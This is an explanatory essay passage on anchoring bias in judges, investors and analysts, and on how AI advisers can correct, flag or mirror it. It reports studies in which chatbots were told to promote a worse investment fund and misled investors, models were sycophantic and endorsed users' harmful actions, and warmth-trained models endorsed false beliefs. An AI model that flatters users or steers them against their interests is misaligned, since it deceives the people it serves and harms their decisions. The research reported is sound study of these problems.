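Legislatures and sentencing commissions already use anchors on purpose. *Criminal Sentencing by Preferred Numbers* contrasts US guidelines, which often use a grid of offence seriousness against criminal history, with the more flexible written guidance in England and Wales. A judge who gives a guideline its legal weight isn't anchored in the strict sense, because the number is supposed to influence the sentence.

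Excess influence is easier to see when the number is wrong. Rachlinski and colleagues cite a study of Maryland courts in which mistakes on guideline forms changed the sentences judges imposed. A court AI's miscalculation would probably do the same. Even a correct figure can have unwanted effects. In another of Rachlinski and colleagues' experiments, reminding judges of a legal maximum for damages raised their awards, so displaying the top of a sentencing range could lengthen the sentence for a minor offence.

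Rachlinski and colleagues argue on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that well-made guidelines can limit the influence of irrelevant numbers, though the guidelines may create other structural problems.

In a 2014 article on anchoring in federal sentencing, Mark Bennett, then a US federal judge, proposed that judges look at the guideline range only after working out a tentative sentence from the other factors the law tells them to consider. This is the same order as AI-second, with the guideline range in place of the AI's advice. The proposal is in tension with the Supreme Court's ruling in Gall v. United States (2007), which made the range the starting point for sentencing, although judges may depart from it.

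The evidence on order is mixed. Englich reports experiments in which the prosecutor's anchor had no effect when the defence made its demand first. Imhoff and Nickolaus found in a much larger experiment that order made no difference. However, their students could turn back to either demand and did not write down a sentence between the two, so neither set of experiments tested Bennett's idea. The case for it is that it creates a record. If a judge writes "five months", reads the range and changes to eight, the judge can ask what the range added.

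### What a judge did with risk scores

A risk score estimates what a defendant might do, so researchers can at least compare it with what defendants actually do. The Public Safety Assessment, used in many US courts, predicts from age and criminal history whether an arrested person will miss a court date or commit a new crime before trial. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a randomised trial gave a judge the assessment in some bail cases and withheld it in others. The judge was free to ignore the recommendation that came with it.

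In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or defendants' behaviour. Tentative evidence suggested that it led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men whom it rated as risky. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed the same trial in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* and found that the recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that following the algorithm alone would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge.

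So the score was not a powerful anchor, but it did not help much either. The judge could already see the age and criminal record used to calculate it. The score was also a rating rather than an amount of bail or a number of months, and anchors have less influence when their units differ from the answer's. This trial can't rule out that a tool that recommended "eight months" could have a much stronger influence.

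### Alerts in Chinese courts

Chinese courts have gone further in building software that compares a judge's draft with past judgments. The software extracts features like the offence, the sum stolen and any confession, finds similar cases, and issues a warning if the proposed sentence differs too much from the sentences in those cases. The Supreme People's Court endorsed warnings about deviating judgments in its 2022 opinions on AI in the judicial system.

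Under the same document, AI may not decide cases in place of judges, its output is only for reference, and judges remain responsible for their decisions. But 2021 guidance from the Supreme People's Court says senior court officials should supervise certain cases, including those that may conflict with judgments in similar cases. A judge who departs from the pattern may therefore have to explain the decision to a superior, which gives the alert weight even though it is not formally binding.

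Alerts of this kind will often wrongly suggest anchoring. With a threshold of 1.5 standard deviations in either direction, software would flag about 134 of every 1,000 sound sentences. It would also miss a judge who followed the prosecutor's recommendation if the resulting sentence happened to be typical.

The range of sentences that avoid a warning can also narrow over time. If judges adjust their drafts to avoid warnings, the adjusted sentences enter the database and reduce the spread. If the standard deviation in the shoplifting cases falls from 2 months to 1.5, the same threshold flags a sentence 2.25 months from the average instead of 3. Judges would then have less room to account for unusual facts, even though the law had not changed.

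### Independence and the duty to give reasons

Judicial independence means that judges decide according to the law and the evidence, without pressure from the government, the parties or other judges. It protects defendants, and it doesn't entitle a judge to be swayed by an irrelevant number. An AI that points out a possible anchor can therefore support independence, as long as it doesn't put new pressure on the judge. For that reason, a warning sent only to the judge is easier to defend than one also sent to the judge's superior.

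One advantage of correction is that the judge can examine the AI's reasons and reject them. But a precise figure from the court's software may look like an official answer, even though the company or ministry that designed the software chose which cases count as similar. The prosecution and defence need to see the figure and how the software produced it so that they can challenge it, because it may have changed the sentence.

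An AI that mirrors the judge by drafting a persuasive justification for eight months may be defending the prosecutor's number as if it were the judge's own, even though mirroring appears to be the most respectful option. Judges usually have to give reasons so that the defendant can understand the sentence and a higher court can review it. Reasons written to fit a number already chosen make that review harder, because they leave out what influenced the judge.

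Requiring judges to give reasons may not reduce their anchoring. Making people justify their choices helps in some settings, but when Rachlinski and colleagues asked administrative law judges to explain their awards, an irrelevant anchor had as much influence as before. Judges can't mention an influence they haven't noticed. An AI that flags a specific departure and asks about it gives them more to examine than a general request for reasons does.

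Current guidance also favours leaving the analysis to the judge. The judiciary of England and Wales tells judges they are personally responsible for anything produced in their name, and advises against using AI chatbots for legal analysis. The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they help judges interpret facts and apply the law, and says a human must make the final decision. In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score at sentencing but not treat it as the deciding factor, and required them to give reasons for the sentence that were independent of the score.

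For the shoplifting case, these rules and the evidence on competing numbers suggest that the AI should flag the possible anchoring and show comparable cases. The software would search for those cases using only the facts, before anyone adds the prosecutor's demand to the file. One AI model barely responded to the dice totals that swayed the lawyers, but a prosecutor's demand looks like real information and could sway a model more. After the judge wrote a tentative sentence with reasons, the judge and both parties would see the full spread of past sentences. The AI would then ask which facts justify eight months when most similar cases ended in shorter sentences. The sentence may well stand if the judge answers that the woman threatened a guard, but there is good reason to reconsider it if the judge can point only to the prosecutor's request.

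## How should an AI respond to an anchored investor or analyst?

An investor bought shares at £50 each, and the shares now trade at £32. The investor tells an AI that they will sell once the price gets back to £50. The purchase price may affect their tax bill, but it has no bearing on what the shares will do next. But the investor may have a good reason for waiting, and the AI doesn't know whether they need the money next year or in twenty years.

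An AI can check more of the facts here than in a sentencing decision, because funds publish their fees, and forecasts can eventually be compared with the actual figures. But whoever provides the advice often earns more from one answer than from another.

### Asking prices, recent figures and purchase prices

In 1987 Northcraft and Neale had estate agents tour a house in Tucson, Arizona, and estimate its value. The agents received the same information pack except for the asking price. Those who saw $65,900 valued the house at $67,811 on average, and those who saw $83,900 valued it at $75,190. The difference between the valuations was 41% of the difference between the asking prices (an anchoring index of 0.41), compared with 48% for business students who did the same task. The sample was small, and few of the agents listed the asking price among their main considerations.

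Professional forecasters can anchor on recent data. Campbell and Sharpe, in a 2009 study of forecasts of monthly US economic statistics, found that the consensus stayed too close to the figures of the preceding months. If forecasters give their best estimate a weight of λ and recent figures the rest, part of their error becomes predictable:

expected error = ((1 − λ) ÷ λ) × (forecast − recent average)

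Suppose the economy has been adding 100,000 jobs a month, the evidence now points to 200,000, and λ is 0.8. The forecast will be 180,000. The formula gives 0.25 × 80,000, or 20,000, which equals the shortfall. An AI with a long record of past forecasts could estimate λ and add the 20,000 back. Correcting a habit of the whole group is easier than deciding whether one analyst is anchored today. Investors might not profit from the correction, however, because Campbell and Sharpe found that bond markets already allowed for the predictable part of the error.

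Purchase prices affect decisions to sell. In a 1998 study of 10,000 accounts at a US discount broker, Odean found that investors sold 14.8% of the winning shares they could have sold but only 9.8% of the losing ones, although US tax rules usually favour selling losers. Economists call this the disposition effect. It may not be anchoring in the strict sense, because an investor waiting to get back the £50 they paid may know that the shares are worth £32 and hate taking a loss. In that case the investor's valuation is already right, and an AI that tried to correct it would not address their reason for holding the shares.

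In a 2021 meta-analysis of 53 studies of what people would pay for goods or accept to sell them, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides found smaller anchoring effects than early experiments had. The anchor's relevance was among the most important influences on the size of the effect. An asking price or last month's figure is a relevant anchor, so the smaller average effect should reassure a valuer or forecaster only a little.

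### Advisers who agree when it pays

The best-known evidence of mirroring for commercial reasons comes from human advisers. In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) had trained auditors visit financial advisers, posing as clients with different portfolios. Some portfolios reflected return-chasing, or buying whatever had recently gone up. This mistake benefits advisers because it generates trading and sales of expensive funds. Other portfolios offered advisers less, such as a well-diversified set of low-fee index funds, which track a market.

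Advisers failed to correct their clients' biases and often reinforced the ones that benefited the advisers. They encouraged clients who chased returns, but pushed clients with index funds towards actively managed funds with higher fees. So the advisers supported a client's mistake or argued against a sound strategy when doing so earned them money. A test that only measures how often an adviser agrees with clients would miss this pattern.

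Suppose a client has £200,000, and the adviser earns 0.75% a year if it is in active funds and 0.25% if it is in index funds. Suppose also that the client has a 10% chance of leaving if told they are making a mistake. Agreeing with a client who wants active funds earns the adviser £1,500 a year. Correcting them earns £500 if they stay and switch to index funds, or £450 on average. With a flat fee of £1,000 a year, agreeing would earn £1,000 and correcting £900. The flat fee cuts the extra income from agreeing from £1,050 to £100, but the risk of losing the client keeps it above zero.

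An AI provider faces similar incentives if it earns commissions or depends on subscription renewals. But flattery may be a poor way to keep customers, because participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study did not prefer the more sycophantic chatbot.

Bad advice can also be sincere. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, cite research showing that some advisers put their own money into the costly products they recommend. A model trained on those advisers' records could learn their habits without anyone instructing it to favour a product.

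### A traffic light for used-car prices

In *Overcoming Anchoring Bias*, Haag, Stingl and colleagues (2023) tested a correction that doesn't state a number. They asked 390 people in Germany to estimate the market prices of six used cars from real listings. Some saw an AI's rating of the asking price, shown as a traffic light. Green meant the price was within 10% of the AI's valuation, yellow within 20%, and red further away.

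People who saw the asking price gave estimates averaging €10,925, compared with €9,419 among people who didn't. An advertisement for a €60,000 garage also raised estimates, but only when the listing showed no asking price. Estimates were generally more accurate with an asking price than without one, so hiding the asking price would have removed useful information along with the bias.

In Haag and colleagues' study, the traffic light mainly made people trust fair prices more and did little to reduce the influence of unfair ones. With a green light, people's estimates were about €1,900 closer to the asking price than those of people without AI, which is sensible when the price is fair. With a red light, they were only about €460 further away. Haag and colleagues conclude that the traffic light reduced the influence of unfair prices, but the statistically significant result is the difference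 between these two effects, and most of that difference comes from the green light.

The AI also did not significantly improve accuracy, even though the test favoured it. Haag and colleagues used the model's own valuations as the true prices, so anyone who moved towards them counted as more accurate.

A red light may be too vague to help much. One Opel Corsa had an asking price of €7,500 and an AI valuation of €5,193. A buyer who knew the thresholds could tell from the red light that the valuation was below €6,250, but not that it was about €1,000 below that. Giving the number and the mileage or age that justified it would have told buyers more. An explanation alone was not enough, because a chart of how each feature affected the car's predicted price did not reduce anchoring when people saw it without the traffic light.

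### Repeated advice on credit ratings

A credit analyst usually has last year's rating on file as an anchor. In *When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, Lee, Woo and colleagues had 257 business students in South Korea rate 30 anonymised companies on a 20-point scale over about two months. About half the students saw each company's rating from the previous year. After each first estimate, an AI gave its own rating, and the students could keep or change theirs.

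They changed their rating about a third of the time. Each extra point of disagreement with the AI made them more likely to change it, by about 7 percentage points without the previous year's rating and 5 with it. Those who changed their rating moved a smaller share of the way to the AI's rating when the gap was bigger. For each extra point of disagreement, that share fell by only 0.2 percentage points without the previous year's rating and by 1.4 with it.

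Last year's rating made the students somewhat less responsive to an AI that disagreed with them. An AI advising a credit analyst could counter this by explaining what has changed since last year, such as a new loan or a lost customer, because that gives the analyst a reason to change the rating.

The AI was more accurate than the students, so those who moved further towards its rating ended up more accurate. Lee and colleagues found that first estimates kept influencing the students even with practice. The students had little chance to correct this because they saw only their overall performance after each session of ten companies, not which ratings they had got wrong.

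For half of the students, the AI also used their first estimates to calculate its advice. This is mirroring by design, so a small gap may only mean that the AI had partly copied the student.

### Does it help to see the advice first?

Joaquin (2023), in *The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice*, tested how the order of advice affects a related bias, conservatism, which is changing one's mind too little in response to new evidence. In the experiment, 183 online workers played venture capitalists and estimated start-ups' chances of success. Without advice, they overrated weak start-ups and underrated strong ones.

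| Condition | Average error |
|---|---|
| No advice | 20.7 percentage points |
| AI-second | 18.6 percentage points |
| AI-first | 12.7 percentage points |

People did clearly better when they saw the AI's number before coming up with their own than when they saw it afterward. Seeing it afterward was not significantly better than having no advice. Joaquin attributes this to people anchoring on whichever number came first.

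But here, as in Everett and colleagues' trial, AI-first had an advantage because the AI was more accurate than the people using it. Its advice was always exactly right, although participants were told it was 80% accurate. The result therefore applies better to calculating fees than to picking stocks.

People in the AI-first group would have scored perfectly by copying the advice they had just read, but even their answers were nearly 13 points away from it.

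### When software manages the portfolio

Automated portfolio advisers, or robo-advisers, turn facts about a client into a recommended mix of investments, and some also carry out the trades. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Alberto Rossi studied investors who adopted a robo-adviser and found that it reduced the disposition effect and trend chasing but did not eliminate either.

The benefit depended on how diversified investors were at the start. Those with fewer than five stocks became better diversified, and their portfolios performed better and fluctuated less. Those with more than ten stocks hardly changed their diversification and traded more, but their average performance didn't improve. The most diversified investors paid much higher fees. A tool that makes it easy to act on advice can therefore cost clients money when their portfolios need little correction. An AI should be willing to say that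 a portfolio needs no changes, though a firm that earns a fee on every trade has a reason to discourage that reply.

The pattern was more favourable at a large US service that combines software with human advisers. Rossi and Utkus (2020), in *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?*, found that after joining, people who had managed their own investments held fewer individual stocks and active funds and more low-cost index funds. They also stopped favouring companies from their own country. Their returns improved relative to risk, mostly because they took less risk.

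Neither study isolates anchoring. When a robo-adviser sells a losing share, it does so regardless of what the client paid, so the purchase price doesn't influence the decision. This avoids the bias but doesn't teach the client about it, and it works only if the client doesn't override the software.

### A chatbot that could promote either fund

Greubel and colleagues gave an AI the power to help or mislead and measured both effects. Their experiment, which they ran online in April and May 2026, included 2,300 people in the role of investors. Each investor first decided how much of a regular income of 100 units to put into an index fund in each of six periods. Then they chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index:

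- Provider A charged 2 units for each purchase and took 9% of the final value.
- Provider B charged 6 units for each purchase and took 3% of the final value.

Whatever the market does, the final value is proportional to:

(amount invested − purchase charge) × (1 − percentage fee)

Someone investing 45 units gets 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 with Provider A and 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 with Provider B, so A is better. For someone investing all 100 units, the figures are 89.2 and 91.2, so B is better. B becomes better above about 67 units. Market returns multiply both results equally, so the better fund stays better in every market, and choosing the other is an error whatever the investor's appetite for risk.

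The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini. When the researchers asked it neutrally which fund was better, it answered correctly 99% of the time. In the experiment, they told it to promote one of the two providers, chosen at random, without suggesting any arguments. In one version, the chatbot appeared as a neutral AI adviser. In another, it belonged to the investor's bank, and investors knew that another participant, playing the bank, would get a bonus depending on their choice. Other investors chatted with a human who earned a commission for selling one of the funds.

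| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human without financial training | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by about 24 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by about 29 when it promoted the worse one. On these figures, a chatbot would have to promote the better fund at least 56% of the time for investors to choose better with it than without it.

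Telling people about the bank's interest made no detectable difference. Investors did not learn which fund would earn the bonus or how large it was, and a more specific disclosure might work better. But Greubel and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment in which chatbots steered shoppers towards sponsored products, and explicitly labelling the sponsorship didn't significantly reduce the effect.

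Understanding the choice gave investors only limited protection against bad advice. Among those for whom Provider B was better, 88% chose correctly without advice, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted Provider A. Among investors for whom A was better, only 28% chose correctly without advice, perhaps because they went by the percentage fee, which resembles the headline cost of a real fund. An honest chatbot raised that figure to 74% in the neutral version and 86% in the bank's.

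The chatbots moved people more than the untrained humans did, in both directions. The comparison with professionals is less certain because that group had only 200 investors. Most investors sent a single message, and both kinds of adviser relied mainly on arguments about fees. GPT-5 mini rated the transcripts for persuasiveness and gave the AI's advice an average of 6.2 out of 9 and the humans' 4.7. Those ratings accounted for much of the difference in influence, but this doesn't prove that better arguments caused it.

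Investors hadn't stated a preference before the chat, so the experiment didn't test whether an AI can correct an anchored person. Someone who had already settled on a fund might have resisted more. The experiment does show that an AI that can correct an investor's mistake can also cause one, and that investors can't easily tell which is happening. They rated their satisfaction with the neutral chatbot 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one.

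### Which parts of the decision belong to the client

The two-fund choice was unusual because one answer was right for everyone investing the same amount. Most financial decisions combine such questions with ones only the client can answer.

An AI should correct factual errors plainly. If a client thinks a fund costing 1.5% a year is cheaper than one costing 0.2% a year plus a small purchase charge, the AI should show the calculation. It should also correct an analyst who has carried last year's growth rate into a forecast after the company lost its biggest customer.

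The client should decide how much risk to take, when they will need the money and what it is for. An investor who keeps a large sum in cash may be planning to buy a house next year, and an AI that "corrects" this towards an average portfolio would replace the client's goal with its own. Greubel and colleagues cite research finding that language models giving investment advice can rely too heavily on a client's stated risk tolerance and respond little to their other circumstances.

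A client's stated risk tolerance can be anchored, just as a seller's minimum price can. A client who sees "60% shares" as the default on a form may answer 60% without thinking about what it means. The AI can't say what percentage is right, but it can explain the consequences. If a client has £100,000 invested with 60% in shares, and share prices halve, the client loses £30,000. The AI could ask how the client would cope with that loss before showing any suggested percentage.

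The AI can flag the purchase price to the investor waiting for £50 by asking, "If you had £32 in cash today instead of each share, would you buy these shares?" If the answer is no, the investor learns that only the £50 was keeping them invested. If they say yes because they expect the company to recover, the AI can check that forecast against the evidence. If the investor would rather hold on than regret selling at a loss, the AI can point out what waiting might cost and leave the choice to them.

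### What the law asks of advisers

Financial law already covers some of this, and it generally applies to the firm whether a person or a program gives the advice. Greubel and colleagues describe the main duties in the European Union and the United States.

Under MiFID II, the EU's investment-services law, a chatbot that uses a client's circumstances to recommend buying a particular fund would generally be giving investment advice. The firm must then act in the client's best interests, manage its conflicts of interest, check that the product is suitable and consider whether an equivalent product would also suit the client. It may not pay staff in a way that encourages them to recommend one product when another would serve the client better. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to make clear that a comparable limit applies to programming an AI to favour a product.

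The EU's AI Act requires firms to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious, but it doesn't require them to say whose interests the AI serves. Its list of high-risk uses doesn't expressly include personalised investment advice.

In the United States, investment advisers owe clients a fiduciary duty, which means putting the client's interests first. Brokers who recommend securities to ordinary customers must follow Regulation Best Interest, which requires them to consider costs and reasonably available alternatives as well as disclose conflicts. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, has stated that recommending the more expensive of two otherwise equal products is not in the customer's best interest.

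A recommendation that mirrors a client's mistake is hard to reconcile with these duties. A firm can't defend recommending an unsuitable fund by pointing out that the client already liked it. The rules may also lead a cautious firm to flag anchoring rather than correct it, even where a correction would help the client more, because a general question about a purchase price probably doesn't count as a recommendation.

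Greubel and colleagues propose a check for the clearest cases. If two products offer the same benefits and one never pays more than the other after fees, the firm should not recommend that one unless it records a fact about the client that reverses the ranking. Regulators could also test a bank's AI by changing only which product earns the bank a commission and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

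## Does an AI that disagrees lose people's trust?

An AI's corrections can't help people who stop using it because it disagrees with them. Regulators can stop a bank's AI from endorsing a client's mistake, but they can't make the client keep using the AI after it points the mistake out. In most experiments, people like an AI somewhat less when it disagrees with them, at least about their own behaviour. Researchers have rarely checked whether people also make worse use of its advice.

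### Four things called trust

A valuer who says "I trust this system" could mean that they enjoy using it, that they think it competent and honest, or that they plan to consult it about the next house. Researchers measure these separately, as liking, stated trust and willingness to use the AI again. None of them shows whether the valuer follows the AI when it is right and rejects its advice when it is wrong, which is calibrated reliance. One simple measure of that is:

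calibrated reliance = share of right advice followed − share of wrong advice followed

The physicians who used CORA, the system for skin conditions, scored about 29 percentage points (64% minus 35%). Physicians who followed all of the advice, or none of it, would score zero.

Only calibrated reliance is good in itself. Liking and stated trust help when the AI is right and do harm when it is wrong, because a valuer who trusts a system that has misread the sales will accept its mistake more readily. Willingness to use the AI again matters as a means:

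average benefit = share of decisions on which people consult the AI × average improvement when they do

Suppose a blunt AI cuts the error in a valuation by £8,000 on average and a flattering one cuts it by £3,000. If valuers consult the flattering AI on 90% of houses, it cuts the average error across all houses by £2,700. The blunt AI does better as long as valuers consult it on more than 34% of houses, so it can be more useful even if its disagreement makes valuers consult it much less often.

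People may also trust the worse adviser more, because they often have to judge advice long before they know how things turned out. Suppose a valuer judges whether each house is worth more than £375,000, and is right 70% of the time. An independent AI that is right 90% of the time will agree with the valuer on only 66% of houses, if their errors are unrelated. An AI that mirrors the valuer will agree every time and be right 70% of the time. A valuer who judges advisers by how often they agree will trust the mirroring AI more.

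### An AI that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments on personal conflicts, involving 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being someone an online forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took that person's side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had told the AI to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

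After these live chats, people who had talked to the agreeable AI rated the quality of its replies 9% higher than the other group rated the disapproving AI's. They reported 8% more trust in its competence and 9% more in its integrity, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They were also more convinced that they had been in the right, and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

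These losses are fairly small, given that the AI spent a whole conversation treating the user's behaviour as unjustified. Trust and willingness to return differed by 0.4 to 0.6 points on scales of about seven points. The experiments had no neutral version for comparison because, as Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies as approval.

The disapproving AI wasn't necessarily more accurate either, because the researchers chose conflicts in which each side had a reasonable case. The live chats therefore show how people react to disapproval, which is harsher than telling a valuer that comparable houses sold for £350,000.

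In one of the other experiments, Cheng and colleagues gave 801 people the same set of replies but told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, by about 0.6 points for competence and 1.1 for integrity, yet its replies influenced their judgments just as much. So a firm can't conclude from low trust scores that its valuers are ignoring their AI.

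### What "49% more often" means

Cheng and colleagues also compared 11 AI models with human advisers and reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. The underlying figures are in percentage points, although it is natural to read the result as a relative increase, and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes it as "49 percent more likely than a human".

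A 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues covers 3,027 requests for personal advice, with human replies from popular Reddit comments and professional columnists. Its main comparison counts only replies that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected what the user had done, but readers can also use its tables to calculate the share of all replies.

| Replies counted | Humans who endorsed | AI models that endorsed (average) | Difference |
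|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that took a clear position | 39% | 87% | 48 points |
| All replies | 12% | 25% | 13 points |

Either way, the models endorsed users' actions at least twice as often as the humans did, so "49 percent more likely" understates the relative difference. But the 48-point gap depends on leaving out most replies, which took no clear position. When all replies are counted, two of the smaller models did not explicitly endorse users noticeably more often than humans did.

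The overall 49% appears to be the average of three results: 48 on the advice questions, 51 on forum posts and 47 on descriptions of harmful actions. The researchers chose forum posts whose writers the community had blamed, so the human rate was zero by design and a relative increase can't be calculated. The 47% for harmful actions is how often the models endorsed them, with no human rate to subtract. Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

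### Liking one chatbot and learning from another

Hall and Hart (2026) had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default settings. According to Lee's (2026) Korean article about the experiment, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, people liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. People who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking more fully. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

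Hall and Hart treat the longer replies as a sign of deeper thinking, but people also write at length when they are defending themselves. This matters because arguing makes people think of more reasons for what they already believe. In experiments by Tomaino and Jung, participants talked to an AI that was trying to change their minds and that presented itself as either an AI or a person. Tomaino (2026) explains in *From People to Prompts* that people argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI, and were more persuaded as a result.

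People apparently saw little point in arguing with an AI because they thought it couldn't change its mind. When the researchers told them that it could, they argued more and the AI lost some of its advantage. Inviting valuers to challenge an AI's figure may therefore make them more attached to their own. But a valuer who has seen a converted loft needs to be able to say so, and if people are persuaded only because they have given up arguing, they will also be persuaded when the AI is wrong.

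*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral AI, which Cheng and colleagues lacked. In one study, 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled AIs, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging. Of these people, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable AI. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging AI more often praised its objectivity.

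A majority preferred agreement, but 45% of people chose one of the other two options even for a personal problem. A professional who wants an accurate number has more reason to choose an AI for its objectivity, although nobody in the study was in that position.

### Personal conflicts and paid tasks

These preferences seem to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people did not want a chatbot more sycophantic than the ordinary one. Part of the explanation is that Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an already agreeable AI with an even more agreeable one. People could prefer some agreement to none and still find too much of it tiresome.

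The subject of the disagreement also affects how people respond to it. When a participant describes an argument with their sister, a reply that disagrees is a judgment on how they behaved. The AI has heard only one side, no later event will settle who was right, and the participant loses no money by believing a flattering answer. In most of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, people could earn more by deciding well, which gave them a reason to value useful information over reassurance.

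Stakes probably aren't the whole explanation, because a real quarrel can matter far more to someone than a small payment in an experiment. Whether the disagreement touches on who the person is may matter more. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026) reports University of Michigan research in which people turned against chatbots that disagreed with them on social issues. A valuation is closer to a paid task, but telling a valuer with thirty years' experience that they copied the asking price can make the disagreement personal. The AI should therefore discuss the house and the sales, not the valuer's competence.

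### Professionals and visible mistakes

Professionals also tend to prefer advice that matches their own view. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more readily, when the recommendations matched their own judgment.

Psychologists have some reason to trust an AI less when it disagrees with them. If a psychologist is usually right, a recommendation that matches their judgment is more likely to be right than one that contradicts it. This reasoning fails when the psychologist is anchored, because their judgment is then a poor test of the advice. If the AI saw the psychologist's opinion first, as the AI in Everett and colleagues' trial saw physicians' opinions, its agreement is hardly evidence that the recommendation is right.

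An AI that corrects people also makes its own mistakes easier to see. If a mirroring AI endorses a valuer's estimate of £390,000 and the house sells for £350,000, the valuer made the same mistake and may decide the house was hard to value. But if the valuer had a sound estimate of £390,000 and a correcting AI moved it to £350,000, the valuer knows the AI caused the error.

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied how people respond to seeing a model make errors. In several experiments, people could earn money for accurate forecasts of how well business students would do, and chose whether to use a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had first watched the model forecast, and so had seen its errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the human. People also lost confidence in the model faster than in a human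 who made the same mistake.

In a 2018 follow-up, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. They were also more satisfied with the process and had a higher opinion of the model. This suggests letting valuers edit the AI's figure, within limits if necessary. In Collins's reanalysis, people's changes made the model's forecasts worse on average, which is a reason to keep the limits tight.

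Later tests have not always found algorithm aversion. Germann and Merkle (2023), in *Algorithm Aversion in Delegated Investing*, let young adults invest with either a human fund manager or an algorithm. Participants cared about returns and had no strong preference for the human, and they didn't lose confidence in the algorithm any faster than in the human after a mistake. Investors may expect any manager, human or algorithm, to have a bad year. A valuer is likely to forgive an AI more readily for a wrong house-price forecast than for missing a second bathroom.

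### Can an AI disagree warmly?

If people dislike the tone of a correction more than its content, an AI could give the same number in gentler words. Whether this works depends on when the developer adds the warmth.

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models on AI replies rewritten under instructions to sound warmer but preserve every factual detail. *Nature* published the final version in 2026. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals' on the tasks tested. The warm models were also more likely to endorse users' false beliefs, especially when users said they were sad.

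The rewriting model's instructions may help explain this, because they called for validating the user's feelings as well as using caring language. People who talk this way often avoid contradicting each other, and a model that learns the style may also learn to avoid contradiction.

Developers can separate tone from content more easily by adding the warmth afterwards. One of Cheng and colleagues' experiments did this with fixed text, giving 804 people replies that took the same position in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. People trusted the AI's integrity more when it agreed with them than when it disagreed, and this gap was slightly smaller when both replies were warm, though the interval for that effect only just excluded zero.

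A valuation tool could therefore work out £350,000 from the sales, pass the figure and the reasons for it to a separate program that words them kindly, and check that both are unchanged. Ibrahim and colleagues used a similar second step, but to remove approving language from their neutral AI's replies.

Political arguments provide some evidence that polite disagreement can shift people's views. In *Depolarization Through Conversations With AI* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026), chatbots opposed 1,035 people's most polarised political views in several styles, and their positions became less extreme. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes the styles as blunt, receptive (acknowledging the other view and hedging), and receptive with active listening, and reports significant reductions in extremity with the listening version. A less extreme position isn't necessarily more accurate,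 but these people did not simply hold to their views when a chatbot contradicted them.

Warmth can also lead people to trust an AI more than they should. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. Tools for checking the information made them more sceptical. For a valuer, the equivalent would be a link from each figure to the sales behind it.

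Politeness doesn't seem to make up for mistakes that people can see for themselves. In *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors*, about 60% of participants preferred the robot that was polite and correct. Among those who worked with a robot arm, 57% least liked the polite robot that made errors. An office AI differs from these robots, but a valuer who keeps getting wrong figures from a polite AI may well feel the same.

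### After several wrong flags or corrections

Some loss of trust is reasonable. Suppose a valuer starts out trusting an AI's flags about as much as if they had already seen four correct ones and one false alarm. Five of the next ten flags are false alarms. If the valuer counts every flag equally, they will now expect 60% of flags to be right (9 of 15). If they count each new false alarm twice, they will expect only 45% (9 of 20), which is lower than the 50% that were right in the last ten. Only the second way of counting underrates the AI, but in either case the valuer probably won't spend much time on the next flag.

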